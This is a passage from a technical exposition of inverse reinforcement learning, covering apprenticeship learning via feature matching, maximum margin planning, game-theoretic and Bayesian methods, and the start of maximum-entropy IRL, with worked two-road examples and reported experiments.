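Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to get a final policy. The designer can inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one. By Carathéodory's theorem, this requires inspecting at most $k + 1$ policies when there are $k$ features. Alternatively, the learner can combine the policies, which needs no human judgement.

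### One random draw at the start

A mixed policy assigns a probability to each of several ordinary policies. The learner draws one of them at random before the first step and follows it from then on. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations. The learner can therefore reach any point between the feature expectations of the policies on its list, and another quadratic program finds the point closest to $\mu_E$. Once the algorithm has stopped, that point is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$, so the guarantee from the first inequality applies.

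The single draw matters because drawing again at every step would change the average visits. Suppose the driver in the two-road example can also wait at the junction, and chooses between waiting forever and turning right with equal probability. One draw at the start gives average visits of 5.5 to the junction and 4.5 to road R. If the driver tosses a coin at every step instead, long waits become rare, and the averages are about 1.8 and 8.2.

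A driver who decides once and for all at the outset is an odd model of a person, and an awkward controller for a machine. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that a mixture is never necessary. Take the average occupancy measure of the mixture, and in each state choose every action in proportion to its share of the visits:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\, \rho_j(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \sum_j \lambda_j\, \rho_j(s,a')}$$

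where $\lambda_j$ is the probability of policy $j$ and $\rho_j$ is its occupancy measure. This single policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, and therefore the same value under every reward. In the waiting example, the mixture spends 5 discounted steps waiting at the junction and 0.5 turning right from it. The equivalent driver waits with probability 10/11 at each step, and spends 5.5 discounted steps at the junction as before.

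### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm needs no quadratic program to find the weights. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture. The weights are simply the direction from there to the expert, $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. The learner finds the optimal policy for these weights, with feature expectations $\mu_{\text{new}}$, and moves $\bar\mu$ along the straight line towards $\mu_{\text{new}}$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$. The share of the new policy in the mixture is

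$$\alpha = \frac{(\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu) \cdot (\mu_E - \bar\mu)}{\|\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu\|^2}$$

and the shares of the older policies shrink by the factor $1 - \alpha$.

Fifteen years later, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised this as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method from 1956, which minimises a convex function over a region by solving a linear problem at each step. In apprenticeship learning, the function is half the squared distance to $\mu_E$, the region contains the feature expectations of every possible mixture, and the linear problem is ordinary planning. The region can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies. For a grid of 128 by 128 squares with four actions, that is $4^{16384}$, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. These are too many to list, but planning finds one useful corner at a time without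 listing them all.

The expert in the second demonstration set of the two-road example, who turns right two times out of three, makes a good test. Neither of Ng and Russell's methods could do much with this driver. The expert's visits are $\mu_E = (1, 3, 6)$. Start from the policy of always turning left, with visits $(1, 9, 0)$. Then:

- The weights are $(1,3,6) - (1,9,0) = (0, -6, 6)$, which is proportional to $(0, -1, 1)$.
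- The best policy under these weights always turns right, with visits $(1, 0, 9)$.
- The share of the new policy is $108/162 = 2/3$.
- The mixture of one third left and two thirds right has visits $(1, 3, 6)$, an exact match.

The method has copied the expert's behaviour in one iteration, but the weights $(0, -1, 1)$ do not explain that behaviour. Turning left is never optimal under them, so a planner that used them alone would never turn left.

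### How many iterations and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems about their algorithms. According to the first, both versions stop with $t \le \varepsilon$ after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2 \varepsilon^2}\, \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

iterations. The proof measures the progress of a single iteration. The new policy does at least as well as the expert under the weights $\mu_E - \bar\mu$, so it lies at least as far in that direction as the expert does, and moving towards it must bring the mixture closer to the expert. Let $D = \sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$, which is the largest possible distance between the feature expectations of two policies. A distance of $t$ then shrinks to at most

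$$t \cdot \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + t^2}}$$

Therefore $1/t^2$ grows by at least $1/D^2$ with each iteration, so after $i$ iterations the distance is at most $D/\sqrt{i+1}$. With ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, about 1,000 iterations are always enough. The published bound is larger by a logarithmic factor because its proof uses the slowest rate of shrinkage from the start. Zahavy and colleagues removed this factor by applying the known analysis of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm.

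Each iteration includes a complete planning problem, so a thousand iterations could take a lot of computation. Zahavy and colleagues also tried "away steps", which reduce the share of an earlier policy that has proved unhelpful. The number of iterations then grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, but the constant factor depends on the geometry of the particular problem, and they left open how to bound it from the description of the MDP. In their tests on a 5×5 grid and a driving simulator, the version with away steps got closer to the expert than the original did.

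The second theorem is about data. The learner has to estimate $\mu_E$ from demonstrations, and to be within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's value with probability at least $1 - \delta$ it is enough to have

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\, \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

of them. Half of the error $\varepsilon$ goes to the estimate and half to the algorithm. For the estimate to be within $\varepsilon/2$, it is enough that each of the $k$ features is accurate to $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent samples is likely to stray, then gives the required number of samples for each feature.

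With $k = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the largest possible value is 10, so the learner may fall short by a tenth of that. The first factor is $20/0.01 = 2{,}000$ and the logarithm of 400 is about 6, which gives about 12,000 demonstrations. Each can be cut off after 44 steps, which changes the discounted sums by less than 0.1.

The bound is large for ten features because it has to hold for the most erratic expert in the least convenient environment. Most experts require fewer demonstrations. One is enough for the driver who always turns right, because every other demonstration would be the same. For the driver who turns right two times out of three, a normal approximation suggests about 550, while the theorem's bound is about 2,900.

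Some of the excess comes from the proof. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire give a bound for their own algorithm in which the number of features appears only inside the logarithm, and they believe it holds for the projection method too. Because its constant is larger, this bound still requires about 10,800 demonstrations with ten features, but it reduces the number required when there are many features.

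Neither bound contains the number of states. In course slides that share the paper's title, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ge points out that the complexity of the expert's policy does not matter either. This learner only has to estimate $k$ averages and can leave the rest to the planner, whereas behavioural cloning has to learn what the expert does in each kind of situation.

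### A large grid

Abbeel and Ng tested this on grids of 128 by 128 squares, with the same four noisy moves as on Ng and Russell's small grid. They divided each grid into 64 "macrocells" of 16 by 16 squares and gave each macrocell one feature, which marked whether the agent was inside it. Each macrocell had a 10 per cent chance of having a positive reward, so a typical grid had about six rewarded macrocells. The discount factor was 0.99, and the expert followed an optimal policy.

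With the expert's feature expectations known exactly, the max-margin and projection methods converged at similar speeds over 30 iterations, and the projection method did slightly better. The more interesting experiment varied the number of demonstrations and compared apprenticeship learning with three simple ways of copying:

- "Mimic the expert" repeats the expert's action in any square where it has seen the expert, and moves at random elsewhere.
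- A stochastic policy uses the same action probabilities throughout a macrocell, equal to the expert's frequencies there.
- A majority-vote policy always takes the expert's most frequent action in the macrocell.

Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two macrocell policies started out better than mimicry but never reached the expert's level, because a good route needs different actions in different parts of a macrocell. Specifying in advance which macrocells had rewards, but not the size of those rewards, further reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

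For 64 features and an error of a tenth of the largest possible value, the theorem requires about 100,000 demonstrations. The difference probably has to do with how much the planner contributes. It has the transition probabilities for every move, so once a few demonstrations have shown which regions the expert seeks out, it can calculate how to reach them from any of the 16,384 squares. The three copying methods don't use the transition probabilities, so they had to learn from the demonstrations what the planner could calculate. The experiment therefore shows the value of a good model as much as the value of inferring rewards.

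The comparison also favours apprenticeship learning because Abbeel and Ng scored it by the best policy in the set that the algorithm returned, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. A learner without the true reward would have to mix the policies or ask a person to choose. The true reward was also an exact weighted sum of the features, as the theory assumes.

### Five ways to drive

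The second experiment had no true reward. Abbeel and Ng built a highway simulator in which the learner's car travels at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, and sometimes leaving the road is the only way to avoid a crash. Five features recorded the car's position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane.

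One of the two researchers drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. In the "nasty" style, he hit as many cars as possible. In two other styles he kept to the right-hand side, leaving the road to avoid cars in one and returning to the road to hit them in the other. In the last, he stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations on each style, and the experimenters picked a policy by inspection.

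The following figures come from the paper's table. The lane features add up to 1 for each driver, so they can be read as shares of driving time.

| Style | Collision: teacher | Collision: learner | Collision: weight | Right lane: teacher | Right lane: learner | Right lane: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.058 |
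| Right lane nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 | 0.706 | 0.745 | 0.093 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.510 |

Two minutes of driving was enough for the learners to resemble their teachers, though the match was rough in places. The nasty teacher spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32 per cent, and the learner hit other cars slightly more often. Abbeel and Ng claim only that the algorithm mimicked each style qualitatively, because the shortfall in value cannot be measured without a true reward.

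They note that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", though their theory guarantees nothing about them. The collision weights have the expected signs, and the weight is close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars. Other entries are less informative. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left, but the weights of the two lanes are nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The right-lane nasty driver spent 71 per cent of the time off the road on the right, yet that position has a slightly lower weight than the right lane. The distance features, most of which the table omits, may explain this.

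Choosing a policy by inspection also makes the result harder to interpret. After 30 iterations there are dozens of policies, and someone who knows the intended style can pick one that shows it. Some of the information about the style therefore came from the person who chose, and the experiment doesn't show how well an automatically chosen mixture of policies would have driven.

### Copying the expert's mistakes

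A policy that matches the expert's features earns about as much as the expert, and for the same reason it cannot earn much more. If the second driver's true weights are $(0, 0, 1)$, the driver and the mixture both earn 6, while always turning right would earn 9. The driver's left turns may be mistakes, but the mixture repeats them at the same rate.

Syed and Schapire tested this in their own driving simulator, with a deliberately "bad" expert who drove slowly, aimed for other cars and left the road. The projection method produced a driver that had the same rates as the expert, 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Their game-theoretic algorithm outperformed the expert, which it can do when the designer knows which features are good and which are bad.

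A designer who inspects the individual policies may also do better than the expert. In the two-road example, the list contains "always right", and a designer who knows that road R is better would choose it, but this again requires someone to know part of the answer already.

### What the features leave out

The guarantee depends on the quality of the feature list, which a person has to write. Abbeel and Ng show that a small omission causes only a limited loss. If the true reward contains a hidden term of size at most 0.1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner can lose at most 2 in value because of it. In the driving simulator, the features covered only the nearest car in the current lane, so no weights could express a driver's hatred of cutting in front of cars in the next lane.

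One remedy is to use a separate feature for every state-action pair, since these features can together represent any reward. Matching features then means matching the expert's whole occupancy measure. On the large grid this would take 65,536 features, and the theorem would require nearly 200 million demonstrations instead of about 100,000. The learner would also lose its main advantage over plain copying, which is needing only a few averages. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun later kept a limited set of features but allowed the reward to be a nonlinear function of them.

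Features can also be too coarse to determine the behaviour. Suppose a junction leads to four roads, one for each combination of fast or slow and safe or dangerous. An expert takes the fast, safe road half the time and the slow, dangerous road the other half. The expert's expected discounted time is 4.5 on fast roads and 4.5 on safe roads. A learner who splits its time equally between the fast, dangerous road and the slow, safe road has exactly the same feature expectations, although it never uses the same roads as the expert.

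Under any weighted sum of "fast" and "safe", the expert and the learner earn the same, so they are equally good by the theorem's standard. But if the expert cares only about roads that are both fast and safe, the expert earns 4.5 and the learner earns nothing. Many mixtures of policies match the same features, and Abbeel and Ng propose no rule for choosing among them. The result depends on the starting policy and on which optimal policy the planner returns. Ziebart and colleagues made this ambiguity one of their main objections to the method.

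### Weights without a guarantee

The ambiguity of rewards hasn't gone away either, and the two-road example shows how little the weights can mean. Starting from "always left", the projection method found weights proportional to $(0, -1, 1)$ for the second driver, a preference for R. If it starts from "always right" instead, the first weights are

$$(1, 3, 6) - (1, 0, 9) = (0, 3, -3)$$

which is a preference for L. The best policy is then to turn left, its share comes out as one third, and the final mixture is the same as before. The same expert has produced two opposite rewards, and both runs succeeded.

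This happens because the weights point from the learner's current mixture towards the expert, so they reward what the learner should do more of, given what it already does. A learner who turns right too often gets a reward for turning left. As the match improves, the difference between the mixture and the expert shrinks, and when the match is perfect, the projection method's next weights are all zero. The max-margin method ends in a similar way. With both roads on its list, no weights give the second driver a positive margin over both, so the best margin is zero, which the zero reward achieves.

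None of this matters for matching the expert in the same environment, but it matters a great deal when the weights are used in a new one, which was one of the original reasons for inferring rewards. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) inferred the trade-offs between different costs from a few demonstrations and applied them to a robotic car. According to Ge's slides, the demonstrations took place in one parking lot, and the planner then used the learned weights on the map of another. Similarly, a four-legged robot learned 25 weights on a fairly simple board before crossing unfamiliar terrain. The 2004 theorems do not cover this step. They guarantee the performance of a mixture of policies in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, but a new parking lot needs a new policy, which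 the planner has to derive from the weights alone.

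## Margins, games and probabilities over rewards (2006–2008)

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) tried to learn reward weights that also work on maps the teacher has never seen. Two other approaches to the ambiguity of rewards soon followed. Syed and Schapire looked for a policy that does well even under the worst possible weights, while Ramachandran and Amir assigned a probability to every candidate reward.

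### A margin that grows with the difference

In maximum margin planning, the training data consist of several maps, each with a route drawn by a teacher. The maps use the same features, such as slope and vegetation. The learner must find a single list of weights $w$ under which an ordinary planner would reproduce all the routes.

Let $f_i(y)$ be the total features along route $y$ on map $i$, and let $y_i$ be the teacher's route. A loss function $L_i(y)$ measures how much a route differs from the teacher's, for example by counting the cells it enters that the teacher's route does not. The weights should satisfy

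$$w \cdot f_i(y_i) \;\ge\; w \cdot f_i(y) + L_i(y) \quad \text{for every route } y$$

A route has to be worse than the teacher's by at least the number of unfamiliar cells it contains, so a route with forty has to be worse by at least 40. This rules out the zero reward whenever an alternative route contains an unfamiliar cell. The method picks the shortest weight vector that meets the requirement, so there is only one answer.

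Usually no weights satisfy every condition, so Ratliff and colleagues allow violations at a price. In its simplest form, their objective is to minimise

$$c(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \max_y \big( w \cdot f_i(y) + L_i(y) \big) - w \cdot f_i(y_i) \Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of long weight vectors. The maximum covers far too many routes to list. But the loss adds up cell by cell, so the learner can add 1 to the reward of every unfamiliar cell and run the planner on the altered map. This is loss-augmented planning. The bonus for leaving the teacher's route makes the planner find the most tempting wrong route, $y^*$. The weights then take a small step of size $\alpha$:

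$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \alpha \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[ f_i(y_i^*) - f_i(y_i) \big] + \lambda w \right)$$

Weights fall for features that are more common on the tempting route and rise for those more common on the teacher's route. The expression in brackets is a subgradient, which replaces the gradient at the kinks in $c(w)$ where the best route changes. The learner needs only the planner's output, so it can use a fast route-finding algorithm such as A*.

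In the two-road example, the driver always turns right. Suppose the loss is the discounted time on L and the weights start at zero, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The bonus makes L worth 1 per step, so the planner turns left, with visits of (1, 9, 0) against the driver's (1, 0, 9). The weights move to $(0, -0.9, 0.9)$. L is now worth only 0.1 even with the bonus, so the planner turns right, and the weights shrink until the gap between the two roads' weights falls below 1 and the planner turns left again. With a constant step, the weights keep jumping around the minimum at $(0, -0.5, 0.5)$. Ratliff and colleagues prove that constant steps quickly reach a region around the minimum, while steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ reach the minimum itself, but more slowly.

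They tested the method on satellite images. After training on a single route along a road, the planner kept to roads in another part of the map, and after training on a single route through woodland, it kept to the trees. On laser data from a helicopter, they also trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next cell. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes were poor. A trainer who labelled regions by hand as low, medium or high cost produced plausible maps, but the resulting routes were worse than the algorithm's. Most of this evidence is pictures of a few routes, though the method also had the lowest loss on held-out data. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, later let the algorithm construct new features during training and applied it to legged robots as well.

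### When no route is clearly best

Ratliff and colleagues aim to reproduce behaviour, and their method does not assume that the teacher has a reward. This makes the weights hard to interpret when demonstrations conflict.

Suppose the driver who turns right two times out of three supplies three demonstrations, two to the right and one to the left. No weights can make both roads better than each other by a margin. Writing $d = w_R - w_L$, the average violation for $d$ between 0 and 1 is

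$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 9(1-d) + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 9(1+d) = 9 - 3d$$

which falls until $d$ reaches 1 and rises after that. For any $\lambda$ up to 6, the answer is again $(0, -0.5, 0.5)$, exactly as for the driver who never turns left. A driver who turns right 51 per cent of the time would get the same weights if $\lambda$ were below 0.36. The majority determines the answer, and the size of the majority hardly matters.

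The observer could instead treat the driver's average visits as a single policy. Since this policy uses both roads, no alternative enters an unfamiliar state, every loss is zero, and the method returns the zero reward. So when the expert is inconsistent, the designer's choices of loss function, $\lambda$ and data format can determine the result. Ratliff and colleagues' main theorem for learning from one map after another does not cover this case, because it assumes that some weights satisfy all the margins. Under that assumption, the total loss over $n$ maps grows no faster than $\sqrt{n(1 + \ln n)}$, so the average loss per map tends to zero.

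### A game against the worst weights

Syed and Schapire returned to the problem of doing at least as well as the expert on an unknown reward. They describe it as a game in which the learner picks a mixed policy $\psi$ and an opponent then picks the weights that make the learner look worst:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \; \min_{w} \; \big[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \big]$$

The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. The learner can always match the expert by copying it, so $v^*$ is never negative.

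The algorithm starts with equal weights on all $k$ features. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the current weights and computes its feature expectations $\mu$, and each weight then changes by a factor:

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i \, \beta^{\,(1-\gamma)(\mu_i - \mu_{E,i})/4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{2 \ln k / T}}$$

before all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Since $\beta$ is below 1, a feature gains weight when the learner has less of it than the expert. After $T$ rounds, the learner mixes all the policies in equal shares.

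Suppose the features are time on L and time on R, and the driver turns right two times out of three, with 3 visits to L and 6 to R. The weights start equal, so the planner could turn either way; suppose it turns right. It then makes 3 too few visits to L and 3 too many to R, so the weight on L rises and the planner turns left in the second round. Now it makes 6 too many visits to L, which more than offsets the first shortfall, so it turns right again in the third. After three rounds the surpluses and shortfalls cancel and the cycle repeats, so two thirds of the policies turn right, as the driver does.

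Because the weights change by factors, it takes only on the order of $\ln k$ rounds for a feature that starts at $1/k$ to dominate. With exact planning and exact expert averages, the theorem requires

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{81 \ln k}{2\,(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}$$

Syed and Schapire call the improvement over the projection method's $k \ln k$ tremendous when $k$ is large, but their bound also has a large constant. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and ten features, the game's bound is about 9,300 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for the projection method under the sharper analysis. The game's bound becomes smaller at about 220 features. With 10,000 features, it is about 37,000 rounds, compared with a million for the projection method.

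### Knowing which features are good

Non-negative weights require the designer to define every feature so that more of it is better. At the junction, a designer who knows that R is good and L is bad would use time on R and minus the time on L as the features. The same driver scores $(6, -3)$. A learner who always turns right scores $(9, 0)$, which is 3 better on both features, so it beats the driver by 3 whatever the weights are.

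The demonstrations contributed nothing to this improvement. If the designer is wrong and the driver likes L, the algorithm still turns right and the guarantee no longer applies. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, $v^*$ is zero and the learner goes back to matching the expert.

Syed and Schapire's driving experiments show how much their algorithm can learn from the signs of the reward weights. From a fast expert with 1.1 collisions per second, it learned to drive equally fast with 0.5. From a deliberately bad expert, it learned to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. It matched this last result on all three measures when run without an expert.

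Syed and colleagues later wrote the whole game as a single linear program. The unknowns are the learner's occupancy measure $x(s,a)$ and a number $B$, its smallest advantage over the expert on any feature:

$$\max_{B,\,x} \; B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a) - \mu_{E,i} \ge B \;\text{ for every feature } i$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\, P(s \mid s',a'), \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0$$

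where $p_0$ gives the starting probabilities. The second line ensures that some policy could actually produce these visits. One call to a solver replaces hundreds or thousands of planning problems. On a 48×48 grid with a feature for every square, the program took 11 seconds to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value, and the fastest version of multiplicative weights took 1,128.

Speed came at a price when the expert was poor. In another driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learners on 10,000 randomly drawn sets of weights:

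| Expert | Expert's average value | Multiplicative weights | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both methods beat every expert, but multiplicative weights beat them by more. Syed and colleagues suggest that the linear program breaks ties badly when several policies are better than the expert's. This can happen at the two-road junction if the designer adds time at A as a third feature. Every driver spends one step there, so no policy has an advantage on that feature and $B$ cannot exceed zero. Any policy that turns left at most a third of the time, including the driver's own, then solves the linear program. Multiplicative weights keeps some weight on all three features, so its planner turns right in every round.

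### A probability for every reward

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed starting from a prior distribution $p(r)$, which describes the observer's beliefs before seeing any behaviour, and updating it with the expert's actions to get a posterior distribution:

$$p(r \mid D) \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a')}}$$

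Here $D$ is the set of observed state-action pairs, and $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally under reward $r$. An expert who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational. The coefficient $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the game, measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach the optimum.

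The original paper treats the divisor as a constant, although it depends on the reward. Taken literally, this makes the likelihood of a right turn at the junction proportional to $e^{\beta(w_A + 9w_R)}$. Observing the turn would then make a high reward at the junction more probable, although this reward cannot influence the turn, and would provide no evidence about L. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula with the full divisor. Even this version can favour some routes over equally good ones because of how the roads branch, as Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2008.

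For the two-road example, suppose each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and choose $\beta = (\ln 2)/9$, so that every extra unit of $w_R - w_L$ doubles the odds of a right turn. A gap of 1 then means turning right two times out of three, and a gap of 2 means four times out of five. What the driver does on the roads themselves is uninformative because both actions have the same effect. The posterior probabilities, in rounded percentages, are:

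| $w_R - w_L$ | Prior | Always right, 3 trips | Always right, 30 trips | Right 2 of 3 trips | Right 20 of 30 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 33 | 24 | 0 | 38 | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | 38 | 1 | 30 | 72 |
| 2 | 11 | 33 | 99 | 13 | 8 |

Unlike the margin method, this calculation distinguishes the two drivers. It also shows that the observer learns nothing about the junction's weight $w_A$, which is still −1, 0 or 1 with probability one third each, however many trips the observer sees. If waiting at the junction becomes possible, the observer who saw 20 right turns in 30 can calculate a probability of about 19 per cent that waiting would suit this driver better than turning right. None of the methods that return a single reward measures this uncertainty. But the figure depends heavily on the prior, which is the only source of the observer's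 beliefs about $w_A$.

The near-certainty about the driver who always turns right depends on $\beta$. The value used here implies frequent mistakes, so consistent behaviour is best explained by the strongest preference that the prior allows. A driver with a weak preference who never makes mistakes would also always turn right.

### Choosing a prior and a policy

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior when a few goal states have high rewards and the rest low ones. They state that Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The algorithm's L1 penalty therefore corresponds to the Laplace prior, an explicit assumption about rewards that an observer can replace with a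 different prior.

The learner can plan once, for the posterior mean reward, instead of planning for every candidate. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir use this to show that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected shortfall. For the driver who turned right 20 times in 30, R has a higher mean reward than L, so the learner always turns right. If the model is correct, the learner will probably do better than the driver.

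### Sampling the posterior

The posterior mean rarely has a formula, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves around a grid of possible rewards. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward. It always accepts the proposal if the posterior is higher there, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the current one. Over time it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

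Computing the posterior at a new reward normally requires solving the MDP again. PolicyWalk avoids much of this work by storing the optimal policy for the current reward. As long as that policy remains optimal, the action values are linear in the reward and easy to compute. When it stops being optimal, a few rounds of policy iteration starting from it are usually enough to find the new optimal policy.

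Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states $N$, provided that rewards are no larger than about $1/N$. They say this isn't a real restriction because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards, but the likelihood depends on $\beta$ times the reward, so shrinking the rewards without raising $\beta$ makes the assumed expert more random. For a thousand states, the theorem covers only experts whose choices depend very little on their rewards.

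They tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect expert. One had stopped learning before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came much closer than Ng and Russell's algorithm to the true reward, and its policies lost less value. The test suited Ng and Russell's algorithm poorly, because that algorithm favours sparse rewards and the true rewards, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, were non-zero in almost every state. In simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states improved the results further.

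In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues compared margin planning and action-based likelihoods with their own method on real taxi routes.

### Bayesian methods in 2025 and 2026

Computation has been the main obstacle to Bayesian IRL since 2007. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that IRL systems used in practice at large scale, including one for Google Maps, generally learn a single reward, while Bayesian methods have mostly worked only on small problems.

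Recent methods reduce the cost by working backwards from action values. Finding $Q^*$ from a reward requires planning, but finding the reward from $Q^*$ takes one line:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this idea in a sampler that scales better than PolicyWalk and handles continuous states. The 2026 method replaces sampling with a neural network that outputs a Gaussian distribution over action values, including the correlations between them. The correlations matter because some uncertainty is shared. At the junction, for example, $w_A$ adds the same unknown amount to the value of both turns. Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on grids, a lunar lander, a highway simulator and two Atari games, and claim it is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels.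 It relies on approximations and learns uncertainty only where it has data, so they recommend adding states that the expert did not visit.

Multi-agent problems are another extension. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers posteriors over what each agent wants for itself and how much it cares about the others.

A posterior can also help an observer decide which demonstration to request next. An earlier rule starts demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) show that this rule can keep choosing the same state forever. In the two-road example, it would keep putting the driver on road R, where the actions remain unpredictable because both are equally good. Their rule chooses the starting state that should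 reveal most about where the learner's policy loses value. For finite problems in which the observer knows $\beta$ and the transition probabilities, they prove bounds on how many demonstrations this rule needs to make the policy nearly optimal with high probability.

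## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (2008)

A learner can match an expert's feature counts in many ways, and Abbeel and Ng left open which one to choose. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, give an example of a bad choice. Suppose a taxi driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model can match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that trip until it has covered the 136.3 miles and 12 bridges. By Abbeel and Ng's standard this model is as good as the driver, but it would be useless for predicting a route.

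In their main 2008 paper on the method, Ziebart and colleagues choose among the matching distributions using a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes published in 1957. Jaynes recommended that, when we know only some averages of a distribution, we choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with these averages. Any other choice would favour some outcomes for reasons that aren't in the data.

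### The least committed distribution

Let $\zeta$ be a path, $f(\zeta)$ its feature counts and $\tilde f$ the expert's average counts over the demonstrations. The entropy of a distribution $p$ over paths is $-\sum_\zeta p(\zeta) \ln p(\zeta)$. It is zero when one path is certain and largest when all paths are equally probable. The problem is then

$$\max_p \; -\sum_\zeta p(\zeta) \ln p(\zeta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\zeta p(\zeta) f(\zeta) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\zeta p(\zeta) = 1$$

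The standard technique for a problem like this is to give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a number that acts as the price of violating it. Let $w$ hold one multiplier per feature and let $\kappa$ be the multiplier for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(\zeta)$ to zero gives

$$-\ln p(\zeta) - 1 + w \cdot f(\zeta) + \kappa = 0$$

so $p(\zeta)$ is a constant times $e^{w \cdot f(\zeta)}$. The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the constant:

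$$p(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{w \cdot f(\zeta')}$$

The divisor $Z$ is the partition function. If $w \cdot f(\zeta)$ is taken as the reward of a path, paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Because entropy is strictly concave, every other distribution with the same averages has lower entropy.

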